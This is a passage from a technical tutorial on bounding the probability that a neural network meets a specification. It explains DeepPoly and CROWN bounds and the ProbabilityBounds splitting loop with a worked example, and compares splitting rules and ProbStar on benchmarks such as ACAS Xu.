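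A result can be undecided for two reasons. The left half is undecided because DeepPoly's bounds are too loose there, an outcome that *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls "unknown". The whole square is undecided because it contains both safe inputs and counterexamples, so even perfect bounds could not prove it all safe or all counterexamples.

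Smaller boxes help in both situations because they narrow the neurons' ranges, which leaves fewer neurons unstable and makes the lines fit better. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds from CROWN, a close relative of DeepPoly, approach the true value of g as a box shrinks to a point. The boxes are also easy to process in parallel. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of them at once.

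### CROWN and α-CROWN

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN shortly before the DeepPoly paper appeared. The two methods are almost the same for ReLU networks. They share the upper line, back-substitution and the rule of choosing 0 or z by area, and Singh, Laurel and colleagues treat them as a single method.

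DeepPoly and CROWN differ slightly in how they break ties. When u = −l, DeepPoly chooses 0 and CROWN chooses z. On the whole square, CROWN's choice gives g ≤ 1 − 2·x1, and the right side can be as large as 3. This bound is sound but looser than the bound of 1 from plain intervals. A smaller relaxation area for each neuron does not guarantee a tighter bound on g, but a verifier can always compute both kinds of bound and keep the better one.

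Zhang and colleagues compared the area rule, which chooses between 0 and z for the lower line, with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line. On two large image classifiers, the area rule let them certify perturbations 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could, but it took about twice as long in most cases.

The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1, not just 0 or z, because αz never exceeds ReLU(z). In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give each unstable neuron its own α and optimise these values by gradient methods to tighten the bound on g. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) calls this method α-CROWN. The bound is sound for every choice of α in this range, so the user can stop the optimisation at any point. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case with no optimisation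 steps and every α set to 0 or 1.

A box in the worked example shows the benefit. Let x1 range from 0.55 to 0.65 and x2 from 0.3 to 1. The first neuron is active, and the second is unstable with z2 between −0.45 and 0.35. The area rule chooses 0 as the lower line, which gives

g ≤ 1 − z1 = 1 − x1 − x2 ≤ 0.15,

so DeepPoly leaves the box undecided. With α = 1 instead,

g ≤ 1 − z1 − z2 = 1 − 2·x1 ≤ −0.1,

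and the box contains only counterexamples.

The optimisation does not always help. In the left half of the square, the lower bound on g uses only upper lines, which have no adjustable slope, so α-CROWN also returns −1/3. It can improve bounds more in deeper networks, because better slopes can narrow the ranges of later neurons, which changes their upper lines too. Xu and colleagues found that this can give tighter bounds than linear programming with fixed ranges.

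Each optimisation step requires another full pass through the network, and that time could be used to analyse smaller boxes instead. Boetius and colleagues allow either method in their algorithm but used plain CROWN in their experiments.

### Other activation functions

The same procedure works for any activation function that can be enclosed between two lines over an interval. Back-substitution and the test for a box do not change.

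Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped, curving upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If the whole input interval lies on one side of 0, the straight line joining the ends of the graph over that interval is a valid lower bound for positive inputs and a valid upper bound for negative ones. The methods differ in how they choose the remaining lines.

DeepPoly draws a line through one end of the graph. Its slope is the smaller of the graph's slopes at the two ends. The graph is at least that steep everywhere in the interval, so it cannot cross the line. CROWN uses tangents instead. When the interval contains 0, CROWN's upper line starts at the left end of the graph and touches the graph at a point on the positive side, which a binary search can find.

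The choice affects precision. For tanh between −1 and 1, DeepPoly's upper line has slope 0.42 and meets the curve at z = 1. At z = 0, it is 0.34 above tanh, while CROWN's upper line, with slope 0.82, is only 0.05 above. At z = 1, however, CROWN's line is 0.11 too high.

Max pooling, common in image networks, outputs the largest value among several neurons. If one neuron's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, the output equals that neuron's value. Otherwise, DeepPoly bounds the output below by the neuron with the largest lower bound, and above by a constant, the largest of all the upper bounds.

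### Specifications with several constraints

When several constraints must all hold, g is the minimum of their scores. Proving that a box is safe then becomes a different task from proving that it contains only counterexamples.

A box is safe if every constraint holds at every input in it, so a verifier can prove the constraints one at a time. For example, a classifier with ten labels has nine margins, and the box is safe if each margin's lower bound is at least 0. Proving the constraints separately loses no precision, because the smallest value of g over the box is the smallest value that any of the scores reaches there.

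Combining the scores before bounding them can even make the bound worse. Suppose the scores are 1 + x1 and 1 + x2 on the whole square. Each is at least 0, so the square is safe. If a verifier writes their minimum g as a − ReLU(a − b), with a = 1 + x1 and b = 1 + x2, the ReLU neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the neuron is unstable. Its upper line then gives only g ≥ (x1 + x2)/2, which can be as low as −1.

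An input is a counterexample if it violates even one constraint. The easiest way to prove that a box contains only counterexamples is therefore to find one constraint whose score has an upper bound below 0 across the box. For example, if the correct label loses to the same rival everywhere in the box, the margin between those two labels is enough for the proof.

A box can contain only counterexamples even if no single constraint fails throughout it, because different inputs may break different constraints. Suppose the correct label is A, its margin over B is a = x1 − 0.2, and its margin over C is b = −x1 − 0.2, with x1 between −1 and 1. Since a is negative when x1 < 0.2 and b is negative when x1 > −0.2, every input in the box is a counterexample. But each margin reaches 0.8 somewhere in the box, so neither constraint fails throughout.

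The proof has to bound the minimum itself. With the lower line α(a − b) for the ReLU neuron,

g = a − ReLU(a − b) ≤ a − α(a − b) = (1 − α)·a + α·b.

The upper bound is a weighted average of the two margins. DeepPoly's choices, α = 0 and α = 1, each give one of the margins, and both margins have a maximum of 0.8. With α = 1/2, which α-CROWN can choose, the average is −0.2 at every input, so the box contains only counterexamples. Cutting the box at x1 = 0 also proves this, because A then loses to B throughout the left part and to C throughout the right part.

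If meeting any one of several conditions is enough, g is a maximum. Proving that a box contains only counterexamples then requires showing that every condition fails throughout it, while proving it safe requires either showing that one condition holds throughout or bounding the maximum itself. For the rocket-landing controller, a box could be safe even if the engine angle φ is negative in only one part of it and the side thrust F is negative only in the rest.

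## Running the splitting loop and adding up the results

A single DeepPoly analysis rarely decides the whole input space, so the verifier splits the space into boxes, analyses each one, and splits the undecided ones again. This section describes the ProbabilityBounds algorithm from *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025). This is the published version of the paper that proves the bounds valid after every step.

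### The algorithm

ProbabilityBounds keeps a list of boxes that still need work, the current lower bound ℓ on p, and the current upper bound u on p.

1. Put the whole input space on the list as one box. Set ℓ = 0 and u = 1.
2. Select a batch of boxes from the list, for example the ones with the largest mass.
3. For each box in the batch, compute two numbers L and U that enclose g, using DeepPoly or a similar method.
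4. If L ≥ 0, the box is safe. Take it off the list and add its mass to ℓ.
5. If U < 0, the box contains only counterexamples. Take it off the list and subtract its mass from u.
6. Report ℓ and u, and stop if they are good enough.
7. Cut every other box in the batch into smaller boxes, put these on the list in its place, and go back to step 2.

The user can stop the loop at any time, because the last reported pair is always valid. Boxes still on the list, including any in a half-finished batch, count as undecided. Running the loop longer never lowers ℓ or raises u.

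When a specification combines several probabilities, Boetius and colleagues run one copy of the loop for each probability in parallel and combine the latest bounds after each round.

The splitting loop is a form of branch and bound, which conventional verifiers also use. Those verifiers discard safe boxes without recording their mass and stop at the first counterexample, whereas ProbabilityBounds has to continue. Wang and Tsiotras distinguish input splitting from neuron splitting in conventional verifiers. ProbabilityBounds uses input splitting, so every region remains a box whose mass is easy to compute.

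### The worked example, round by round

Take the example network g = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) with uniform inputs on the square from −1 to 1. To keep the run short, let every batch contain the whole list, and cut each undecided square into four equal squares. (Boetius and colleagues cut one dimension at a time, so one of these steps corresponds to two rounds of halving.)

**Round 1.** On the whole square, DeepPoly puts g between −2 and 1. The square is undecided, and the bounds remain 0 and 1.

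**Round 2.** The two left-hand quadrants are safe, with L = 0, as shown earlier. Each has mass 0.25, so ℓ rises to 0.5. In the upper right quadrant, the first neuron is active and the second is unstable, and DeepPoly bounds g between −1.5 and 1, so this quadrant and its mirror image below are undecided. The bounds are now [0.5, 1].

Round 3 splits the two undecided quadrants into eight squares with sides of 0.5, each with mass 1/16. The network's output is the same for x2 and −x2, so listing the four squares in the upper half is enough.

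| x1 | x2 | DeepPoly range of g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.25 to 1 | undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | undecided |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 0 | only counterexamples |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −1.25 to 0 | only counterexamples |

With their mirror images, the counterexample squares have a total mass of 4/16, so u falls to 0.75 and the bounds are [0.5, 0.75].

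The last two squares have U = 0, so they fail the strict test in step 5. They still count, because g can reach 0 only on their borders. Under the strict test, u would still be 1 after this round and about 0.844 after the next. The bounds would remain valid but tighten more slowly.

In round 4, the loop cuts each of the four undecided squares into quarters with sides of 0.25 and a mass of 1/64 each. In the square where x1 and x2 are both between 0 and 0.5, three quarters are safe and one is undecided. In the square above it, both neurons are stable and g = 1 − x1 − x2 exactly. The line x1 + x2 = 1 runs through two of that square's quarters, which stay undecided. The quarter below the line is safe, and the one above it contains only counterexamples.

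Across both halves of the picture, this round yields eight safe squares and two counterexample squares. The lower bound rises by 8/64 to 0.625, and the upper bound falls by 2/64 to 0.71875. The true value, 0.6875, lies between them.

| Round | Side of squares | Analysed | Safe | Only counterexamples | Undecided | ℓ | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
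| 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.625 | 0.71875 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 24 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0.6640625 | 0.703125 |

Four of the six squares left after round 4 contain both safe inputs and counterexamples, so no analysis could decide any of them as a whole. Every input in the other two satisfies the specification, but DeepPoly's lower bound on g there is −0.125. These two are the square where x1 and x2 both run from 0.25 to 0.5 and its mirror image.

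The square with its upper right corner at (0.5, 0.5) stays undecided however often we cut, because g is exactly 0 at that corner. If the square has side s, the second neuron's input ranges from −s to s. The neuron's upper line is (z2 + s)/2, which is s/2 too high at z2 = 0. DeepPoly therefore gives g ≥ −s/2 at the corner, where the true value is 0, so even a small error makes the bound negative. The square's mass falls to a quarter each time we cut, so it reduces the lower bound less and less.

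### Why the bounds are always valid

The soundness proof relies only on the analysis guaranteeing that L ≤ g(x) ≤ U for every input x in the box.

At any moment, each box is in one of three groups: removed as safe, removed as containing only counterexamples, or still on the list. No two boxes overlap, except at borders of zero mass. This is true at the start, when there is only one box, and it stays true after every round because a round only moves boxes between groups or replaces a box with non-overlapping pieces of itself.

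Let S be the union of the boxes removed as safe. Each of these boxes had L ≥ 0, so g is at least 0 throughout S. The boxes don't overlap, so ℓ, the sum of their masses, equals P(S). Let V be the union of the boxes removed because U < 0. By the same reasoning, g is negative throughout V and u = 1 − P(V). The two-sided bound P(S) ≤ p ≤ 1 − P(V) therefore gives ℓ ≤ p ≤ u.

This argument holds whichever boxes the loop selects, wherever it cuts them and however loose L and U are. Poor choices waste time but can't produce a false bound. A cutting rule that lost part of a box would also leave the bounds valid, because the lost part would count toward neither sum and would remain undecided. But if the pieces overlapped, the loop could add the same probability mass twice, which could make the bounds false.

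The proof also assumes that the masses and their sums are exact, but a computer rounds them. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that an implementation has to account for rounding and say their method can be extended to do so, but they leave the extension out of the paper. One remedy is to round every mass down before using it, then round ℓ down and u up after each addition or subtraction. This keeps both bounds valid but widens the gap between them slightly.

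### When the gap shrinks to zero

Boetius and colleagues also prove that ℓ and u both converge to p under four conditions:

- The bounds on g tighten as boxes shrink. When a box shrinks to a point, U − L goes to 0, and for a single point L = U.
- The loop keeps cutting every dimension, so that the sides of the remaining boxes all shrink towards zero.
- The loop eventually selects every box that has positive mass.
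- The probability that g(x) is exactly 0 is zero.

Consider an input x with g(x) > 0, and suppose no safe box ever contains x. Then x always lies in some box on the list. The loop eventually selects and cuts that box, then the piece containing x, and so on. These boxes shrink to the point x, so L approaches g(x). Since g(x) is positive, L is eventually at least 0, and the loop then removes the box as safe, which contradicts the assumption.

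So every input with g(x) > 0 eventually falls in a safe box, except inputs in zero-mass boxes, which the loop may never select. The lower bound therefore rises to the probability that g > 0, which equals p by the last condition. The same argument for inputs with g(x) < 0 shows that the upper bound falls to p.

If every input is a category or an integer from a bounded range, the loop finishes after finitely many cuts. Each box is then a single point, where L = U and the analysis decides it, so the gap is exactly 0.

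Each condition rules out a particular way of getting stuck.

Splitting may never close the gap if L and U don't tighten as the boxes shrink. Suppose L were always at least 0.1 below the true minimum of g and U at least 0.1 above the true maximum. The analysis could then never decide a box containing an input with g between −0.1 and 0.1. In the worked example, such inputs have a total mass of 0.075, so the gap would never fall below 0.075.

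DeepPoly and CROWN don't have this defect, but they don't always give better bounds on a smaller box. In the worked example, DeepPoly's upper bound on g is 0 for the whole right-hand strip but 0.15 for the smaller box inside it that was used to illustrate α-CROWN, because the area rule chooses a different lower line there. A proof of convergence therefore can't assume that the bounds improve with every split. For CROWN, Boetius and colleagues instead construct a looser method, based on intervals, whose bounds always contain CROWN's. The width of the looser bounds is at most a constant times the width of the box, so as the box shrinks, they converge to g and CROWN's bounds must converge too.

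If the loop cut only x1 in the worked example, the gap would never fall below 0.25. Every box would be a vertical strip of full height, and any strip between x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5 would stay undecided because it contains safe inputs near x2 = 0 and counterexamples near x2 = 1.

The paper's formal version of this condition requires only that some descendant of each box be shorter in each dimension. This is too weak for the proof, which requires the sides to shrink in every remaining box. Always halving the longest side meets the stronger requirement. The rule that Boetius and colleagues used in their main experiments isn't guaranteed to meet it, so the bounds from those runs were valid, but there was no proof that the gap between them would close.

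**A box that the loop never selects.** Suppose that after round 3 the loop always took the four newest boxes, starting with the quarters of the safe square where x1 and x2 run from 0 to 0.5. Each batch would contain three safe squares and the undecided one at the corner (0.5, 0.5), whose quarters would form the next batch. The lower bound would keep rising toward 0.5625, but the loop would never select the other three squares left from round 3, which have a total mass of 0.1875.

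The lower bound on p can stay at 0 when g is exactly 0 throughout a region. For example, if a network's score is g = h1 − h2 and the two neurons have the same weights, then g = 0 everywhere and p = 1. In a box where the neurons' output ranges over an interval of width w, interval arithmetic puts g between −w and w. Cutting makes w smaller but never zero, so L is always negative and the lower bound on p stays at 0. DeepPoly can cancel the two neurons, but in less obvious cases a rounding error may still leave L slightly below 0.

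Boetius and colleagues suggest replacing the condition g ≥ 0 with g ≥ ε for a small positive ε. A ReLU network has only finitely many flat pieces, so ε can be made arbitrarily small while still differing from the value of g on each of them. The new condition is stricter, so a lower bound on its probability is also a lower bound for the original. An upper bound for the new condition may not hold for the original. In the example of the identical neurons, g doesn't reach ε on any input, so the stricter condition has probability 0 while the original has probability 1. Loosening the condition to g ≥ −ε instead gives an upper bound for the original.

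### How the number of boxes grows

The loop converges, but it can be slow. Its running time depends mainly on how many boxes it has to split, and those boxes are concentrated near the decision boundary, the set of inputs where g changes sign.

Suppose U − L is at most C times the width w of a box, for some constant C that depends on the network. In an undecided box, L is negative and U is at least 0, so both are within C·w of 0. Since g lies between them, every input x in the box has |g(x)| ≤ C·w. The loop can therefore finish with large boxes far from the boundary, where |g| is large, but it needs small boxes close to the boundary.

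The example follows this pattern. From round 3 onwards, when the squares have side s, 1/s of them lie along the two diagonal pieces of the boundary and two more touch the corners at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Each has a mass of s²/4, so

gap = (1/s + 2) · s²/4 = s/4 + s²/2.

Halving s roughly halves the gap and doubles the number of undecided squares. A gap below 0.01 requires s = 1/32, which leaves 34 undecided squares after 165 analyses in total. A gap below 0.001 requires s = 1/256, which leaves 258 undecided squares after 1,085 analyses. With two inputs, an extra decimal place therefore takes less than ten times as much work.

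Each additional input makes this worse. Suppose a network has d inputs, uniform on [0,1], and the loop has cut every side into n equal parts. This gives n^d boxes, each with mass 1/n^d, in n^(d−1) columns parallel to the last axis. Suppose also that the boundary crosses every column, as it would if the specification required the last input to exceed some threshold that varied with the others. Then at least one box in each column contains both safe inputs and counterexamples, so at least n^(d−1) boxes are undecided, with a total mass of at least 1/n.

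For a gap of 0.01, n must be at least 100. At that point, at least 100 boxes are undecided with two inputs, 10,000 with three, 100 million with five, and 10^18 with ten. Halving the gap multiplies the number of undecided boxes by 2^(d−1), which is 16 for five inputs and 512 for ten. The loop can run out of memory as well as time because it has to store these boxes. With five inputs, each box takes ten numbers, so 100 million boxes fill 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

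This calculation assumes boxes with equal sides. If the boundary hardly depends on some inputs, the loop can leave those inputs uncut, which reduces the effective dimension. If g depended only on the last input, a single cut in the right place might be enough.

Boetius and colleagues saw the same growth with their census data. One input variable gives two possible inputs, four give 38,000, and eight give 2.4 billion. Their method took less than half an hour with up to seven variables but exceeded its one-hour limit with eight. The number of neurons mattered much less. With four variables, networks of up to 10,000 neurons took about as long as small ones. The researchers found this surprising and pointed out that a larger network need not have a more complicated boundary. The larger networks were no better at the task, so size might matter more on a harder task.

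### Faster DeepPoly code

The loop runs the same analysis on the same network millions of times, so any work that doesn't depend on the box should be done only once. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026) applies this idea in a system called Scepter.

During back-substitution, DeepPoly handles large tables of mostly zero coefficients. Before doing the arithmetic, a general implementation has to work out which parts of each table matter and how to store the result. It repeats this work for every analysis, often leaving the graphics processor idle. These decisions depend mostly on the network's architecture, not on its weights or on the box, so Scepter makes them in advance and generates code for that architecture. The same code then runs on one batch of boxes after another. The researchers prove that it computes the same bounds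 as the general version in exact arithmetic.

They tested the effect on input splitting with lsnc_relu, a benchmark of 80 stability properties for a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone. They ran the same splitting procedure twice, with a limit of 25 seconds per property, computing the DeepPoly bounds first with Scepter and then with auto_LiRPA, the library that Boetius and colleagues used. The procedure solved all 80 properties with Scepter, each within 19 seconds, and 12 with auto_LiRPA. Scepter analysed a median of 6.27 million boxes per second on one graphics processor, and its throughput was on average 5.42 times that of auto_LiRPA.

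A fivefold speed-up had such a large effect because, with the slower code, most of the properties needed somewhat more time than the limit allowed. On Cersyve, a second benchmark with 36 cases and a 100-second limit, Scepter solved 33 cases and auto_LiRPA solved 32, although Scepter was 3.37 times as fast on the cases both solved.

These were yes-or-no questions, and the experiment didn't add up any masses. But ProbabilityBounds could use the same code in step 3, so the throughput suggests roughly how fast its loop could run. The table applies this throughput to the earlier calculation, assuming a network that takes as long per box as the drone controller. The table counts only the boxes left undecided at a gap of 0.01, so the whole run would take longer.

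| Inputs | Undecided boxes | Time to analyse them once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10^8 | 16 seconds |
| 6 | 10^10 | 27 minutes |
| 7 | 10^12 | 44 hours |
| 8 | 10^14 | 185 days |

In this calculation, the number of boxes grows as (1/gap)^(d−1), where d is the number of inputs. Code that runs 5.42 times as fast therefore reduces the gap the loop can reach in a given time by a factor of 5.42^(1/(d−1)). That factor is 5.42 for two inputs, but only about 1.5 for five and 1.3 for eight.

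## Choosing which region to split and where to cut it

The choice of box and cut affects only how fast the gap between the bounds shrinks, but the effect can be large. On one benchmark, a better rule for choosing the cut raised the number of solved problems from 8 to 18.

### Taking the heaviest box first

Boetius and colleagues select the undecided boxes with the largest mass, an idea they took from FairSquare. When the loop decides a box, one of the two bounds on p moves by exactly the mass of that box, so deciding the box with the largest mass tightens the bounds the most.

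In the worked example, the six squares left after round 4 have equal masses under uniform inputs but different masses under the Gaussian inputs used earlier (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5). In the upper half, the square where both inputs run from 0.25 to 0.5 has mass 0.022, and the two squares on the line x1 + x2 = 1 have masses 0.014 and 0.008. Cutting the heaviest square into quarters gives three safe squares and raises the lower bound by 0.018. The loop would gain less from either of the other two, even if it decided every point in them.

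A box's probability mass is only an upper limit on what the loop can gain from it. A high-mass box that crosses the decision boundary will yield less, and the loop can't detect this in advance.

Taking the heaviest box first also ensures that the loop eventually selects every box with positive mass, which convergence requires. The loop either decides the heavier boxes or cuts them into pieces whose masses fall towards zero, so every box with positive mass eventually becomes the heaviest one left. Taking the oldest box first would also meet this requirement, but with unbounded inputs the loop would spend as much time on boxes far out in the tails as on boxes near the centre.

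### Choosing the dimension

Boetius and colleagues cut a bounded box in half across one input, and they compare three rules for choosing that input.

The **longest-edge** rule halves the longest side of the box, regardless of what the network computes. Suppose g = x1 + 0.01·x2 − 0.5, with x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 10. The rule cuts x2 four times before cutting x1. This produces 16 boxes, all undecided, because x2 hardly affects g.

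**BaBSB** estimates how much each possible cut would help. For every input, it bounds g on both halves of the cut with interval arithmetic, which takes less computation than CROWN. If the halves have bounds L1, U1 and L2, U2, the cut's rating is the largest of L1, L2, −U1 and −U2. A positive rating means that interval arithmetic alone decides at least one half. In the example, cutting x1 at 0.5 gives a rating of 0, because g is at least 0 on the upper half. Cutting x2 at 5 gives −0.45, so BaBSB cuts x1.

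The rating depends only on the better half. In the worked example, cutting the left half of the square at x2 = 0 produces two safe quadrants, while cutting it at x1 = −0.5 produces one safe strip and one undecided strip, yet both cuts have a rating of 0. The original version of BaBSB, designed for conventional verifiers, compares the lower bounds of the worse halves and would choose the cut at x2 = 0. Boetius and colleagues found that their own version worked best. A conventional verifier has to prove both halves safe, whereas a probabilistic one gains probability mass as soon as it decides either half.

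Interval arithmetic can also be too crude to give a useful estimate. In the right half of the square, cutting at x1 = 0.5 separates a strip that DeepPoly can prove contains only counterexamples, while cutting at x2 = 0 leaves both halves undecided. Both cuts score −1 under interval arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues break such ties at random, because very loose intervals might otherwise make the rule cut the same input repeatedly.

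**Alternation.** BaBSB doesn't guarantee convergence, because it may never cut some inputs. The third rule therefore uses BaBSB for most cuts and cuts the longest edge at every k-th step along each line of descent. In a bounded box with d inputs, d longest-edge cuts reduce every side to at most half the original longest side. This takes at most d·k levels of cutting, or 50 for five inputs and k = 10. The rule guarantees convergence, but not a small gap within any practical time.

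Boetius and colleagues tested the rules on 18 fairness problems from the FairSquare benchmark, with a limit of 15 minutes each.

| Rule | Guaranteed to converge | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Longest edge | yes | 8 |
| BaBSB | no | 18 |
| BaBSB, with the longest edge every tenth time | yes | 18 |

The longest-edge rule was the fastest on four easy problems. The alternating rule took slightly longer than BaBSB, which seems acceptable given the guarantee. The choice of cut mattered more than the method for bounding g, since BaBSB still solved 14 problems with interval arithmetic in place of CROWN.

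This may be partly because most inputs in this benchmark are unbounded. A box that extends to infinity has an infinitely long edge, so the longest-edge rule keeps cutting that edge even if the corresponding input hardly matters. The networks are also tiny, with two or three inputs and one or two hidden neurons, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

All three rules ran out of time on one problem after the researchers restricted its inputs to realistic values, for instance by ruling out negative ages. BaBSB had solved the same problem in 56 seconds without the restriction. The researchers suspect that the restricted distribution puts much more probability on a region where the decision boundary is complicated.

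### Using sampled points to propose cuts

Halving puts the cut at the midpoint, wherever the boundary may be. Li and colleagues use random samples to choose both the input and the position of the cut. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Take the heaviest undecided box, draw random points in it and compute the network's output at each. Some points come from the input distribution and others from a uniform distribution.
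2. If the points include both safe inputs and counterexamples, keep mainly those near the boundary. The position of the boundary in input space is unknown, so the method ranks the points by how far their outputs are from violating or meeting the specification. The chance of keeping a point falls exponentially with its rank. New points replace the discarded ones.
3. Fit a regression tree to these points. The tree is a series of cuts, each across one input, that group points with similar outputs.
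4. Analyse each leaf of the tree, which is a box, with CROWN. Add it to the safe boxes, the counterexample boxes or the undecided ones.

To choose a cut, the tree minimises

(n1·V1 + n2·V2) / L^α,

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of points on the two sides, V1 and V2 are the variances of their outputs, and L is the spread of the points along the input being cut. Dividing by L^α favours long sides and so discourages thin boxes. The effect is weak at the value the researchers used, α = 0.05, where a tenfold larger spread lowers the result by only 11%.

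Suppose the single input x is uniform on [0,1] and g = 0.3 − x, so p = 0.3. Let the points kept in step 2 be 0.24, 0.28, 0.34 and 0.38, with scores of 0.06, 0.02, −0.04 and −0.08. The numerator is 0.0016 for a cut between the middle two points and 0.0051 for either of the other cuts. The tree therefore cuts at 0.31, halfway between 0.28 and 0.34. Everything above 0.31 is a counterexample, so the upper bound drops to 0.31. If the next cut falls at 0.29, the bounds become 0.29 and 0.31. Repeated halving gives bounds of 0.25 and 0.5 after two cuts and needs six cuts to bring the gap below 0.02. The advantage is usually smaller with more inputs, because the boundary then runs at an angle to the axes and no single cut can follow it.

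The method uses random samples only to propose cuts, so the bounds on p remain sound. The leaves of a tree fill the original box without overlapping, wherever the samples land. Even if every sampled point in a leaf is safe, the leaf counts toward the lower bound only after CROWN has proved that all its inputs are safe. Two runs may give different bounds, but both pairs are valid.

Li and colleagues argue that their algorithm must terminate because the standard convergence proof for branch and bound applies to it. But that proof needs the boxes to shrink in every dimension, and they don't show that the tree's cuts ensure this.

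### How the tree method compares with ProbStar

Li and colleagues tested their method on nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs. Its main competitor was ProbStar, which splits the problem by whether neurons are active. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar as a set of points c + Vα, where c is a fixed centre, V is a matrix, and α is a vector of Gaussian variables that must satisfy the linear inequalities Cα ≤ d.

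An affine layer changes only c and V. At an unstable neuron, the method splits the set in two and adds to each half the inequality for one state of the neuron, so the network is exactly linear on every final set. *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, describes an exact mode that follows every set to the output and an approximate mode that drops sets whose probability is below a threshold. In the approximate mode, the gap between the lower and upper bounds is the total probability of the dropped sets.

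ProbStar's sets are polytopes, so they can follow a slanted boundary exactly. But software has to estimate their Gaussian mass numerically, and the accuracy of ProbStar's bounds depends on these estimates.

In the comparison, both methods ignored regions with a mass below 0.00001.

| Network | Tree method: bounds on p | Gap | ProbStar: bounds on p | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.9847 to 1.0000 | 0.015 | 0.9337 to 0.9972 | 0.063 |
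| 2-2 | 0.9241 to 0.9916 | 0.068 | 0.8925 to 0.9804 | 0.088 |
| 2-9 | 0.9540 to 0.9999 | 0.046 | 0.8796 to 0.9997 | 0.120 |
| 3-1 | 0.9233 to 0.9721 | 0.049 | 0.9139 to 0.9695 | 0.056 |
| 3-6 | 0.9150 to 0.9822 | 0.067 | 0.8797 to 0.9792 | 0.100 |
| 3-7 | 0.9236 to 0.9999 | 0.076 | 0.9116 to 0.9977 | 0.086 |
| 4-1 | 0.9617 to 1.0000 | 0.038 | 0.9150 to 0.9990 | 0.084 |
| 4-7 | 0.9134 to 0.9793 | 0.066 | 0.8785 to 0.9792 | 0.101 |
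| 5-3 | 0.9734 to 1.0000 | 0.027 | 0.9540 to 1.0000 | 0.046 |

The tree method has the smaller gap between bounds on every network, but only because its lower bound is better. ProbStar's upper bound is tighter on eight networks and equal on the ninth. For network 1-6, ProbStar's bounds show that the probability of a violation is at least 0.28%, whereas the tree method found almost no counterexample regions.

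A likely explanation is that counterexamples are rare in these networks and lie behind slanted boundaries, which boxes fit badly. ProbStar loses the probability mass of the sets it drops, and since most inputs are safe, most of that loss affects its lower bound. A user who trusts ProbStar's numerical estimates could combine the two results by taking the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound. For network 2-2, this gives a range of 0.924 to 0.980, narrower than either method's own range.

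The tree method was also faster. It took 47 to 386 seconds per network, compared with 145 to 747 for ProbStar, but it ran on a graphics processor, while ProbStar could use only an ordinary processor. Without parallel computing, the tree method was still 2.3 to 23 times as fast.

Li and colleagues chose their settings by trying 250 combinations on network 1-6, so the result on that network is not independent of the tuning. Network 1-6 also has the smallest gap in the table, and the gaps on the other eight networks are 0.027 or more.

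### How much the tree's cuts contribute

The comparison also included plain bisection, which ran for two hours on each network without finishing. It always halved the longest edge, the rule that solved the fewest fairness problems in Boetius and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues didn't test BaBSB or the alternating rule, so we don't know whether the tree method would beat them. They also didn't report the bounds that bisection had reached after two hours, although these would have been valid. Boetius and colleagues ran BaBSB on eight of the same networks and reached gaps of 0.005 to 0.052 within a minute, without a graphics processor. Their inputs were uniform and their version of the property was different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the two-hour timeouts understate what input splitting can do.

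Li and colleagues gave the tree's cuts a fairer test by switching off parts of their own method. With longest-edge cuts only, the average gap on ACAS Xu was 0.065 after 279 seconds. Starting with longest-edge cuts and changing to the tree's rule later reduced the gap to 0.034 in 212 seconds, while using the tree's rule from the start left a gap of 0.061 after 349 seconds. The researchers think the early longest-edge cuts help by preventing long, thin boxes, on which CROWN's bounds are loose. The mix of uniform and distribution-based sampling made little difference on these networks.

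On the rocket-landing controller, which has nine inputs, the tree's rule worked best from the start. It reduced the average gap from 0.92 to 0.25. The table shows separate results for two networks and two properties, obtained without parallel computing.

| Network and property | Gap, tree method | Gap, ProbStar |
|---|---|---|
| Network 0, property 1 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Network 0, property 2 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
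| Network 1, property 1 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Network 1, property 2 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

The improvement over ProbStar is large in three of the four cases, but most of these bounds are still too wide to be very useful. Both methods stopped refining a region once its mass fell below 0.001, so a gap of 0.65 means the tree method left at least 650 boxes undecided.

Li and colleagues also trained networks with tanh neurons to imitate the nine ACAS Xu networks. ProbStar can't analyse these because it requires piecewise linear activation functions, so they compared the tree method only with longest-edge bisection, with a limit of 30 minutes. The tree method finished on all nine networks, with gaps between 0.014 and 0.078. Bisection finished on two and had gaps between 0.016 and 0.232. On the two networks where both methods finished, the gaps were nearly equal, but the tree method took about a minute and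 bisection took 17 to 24 minutes.

The tree method also improved the upper bound here. Bisection's upper bound was 1.0000 on every network, while the tree method lowered it to 0.9448 on network 3-7, which proves that the probability of a violation is at least 5.5%.

### Slanted cuts

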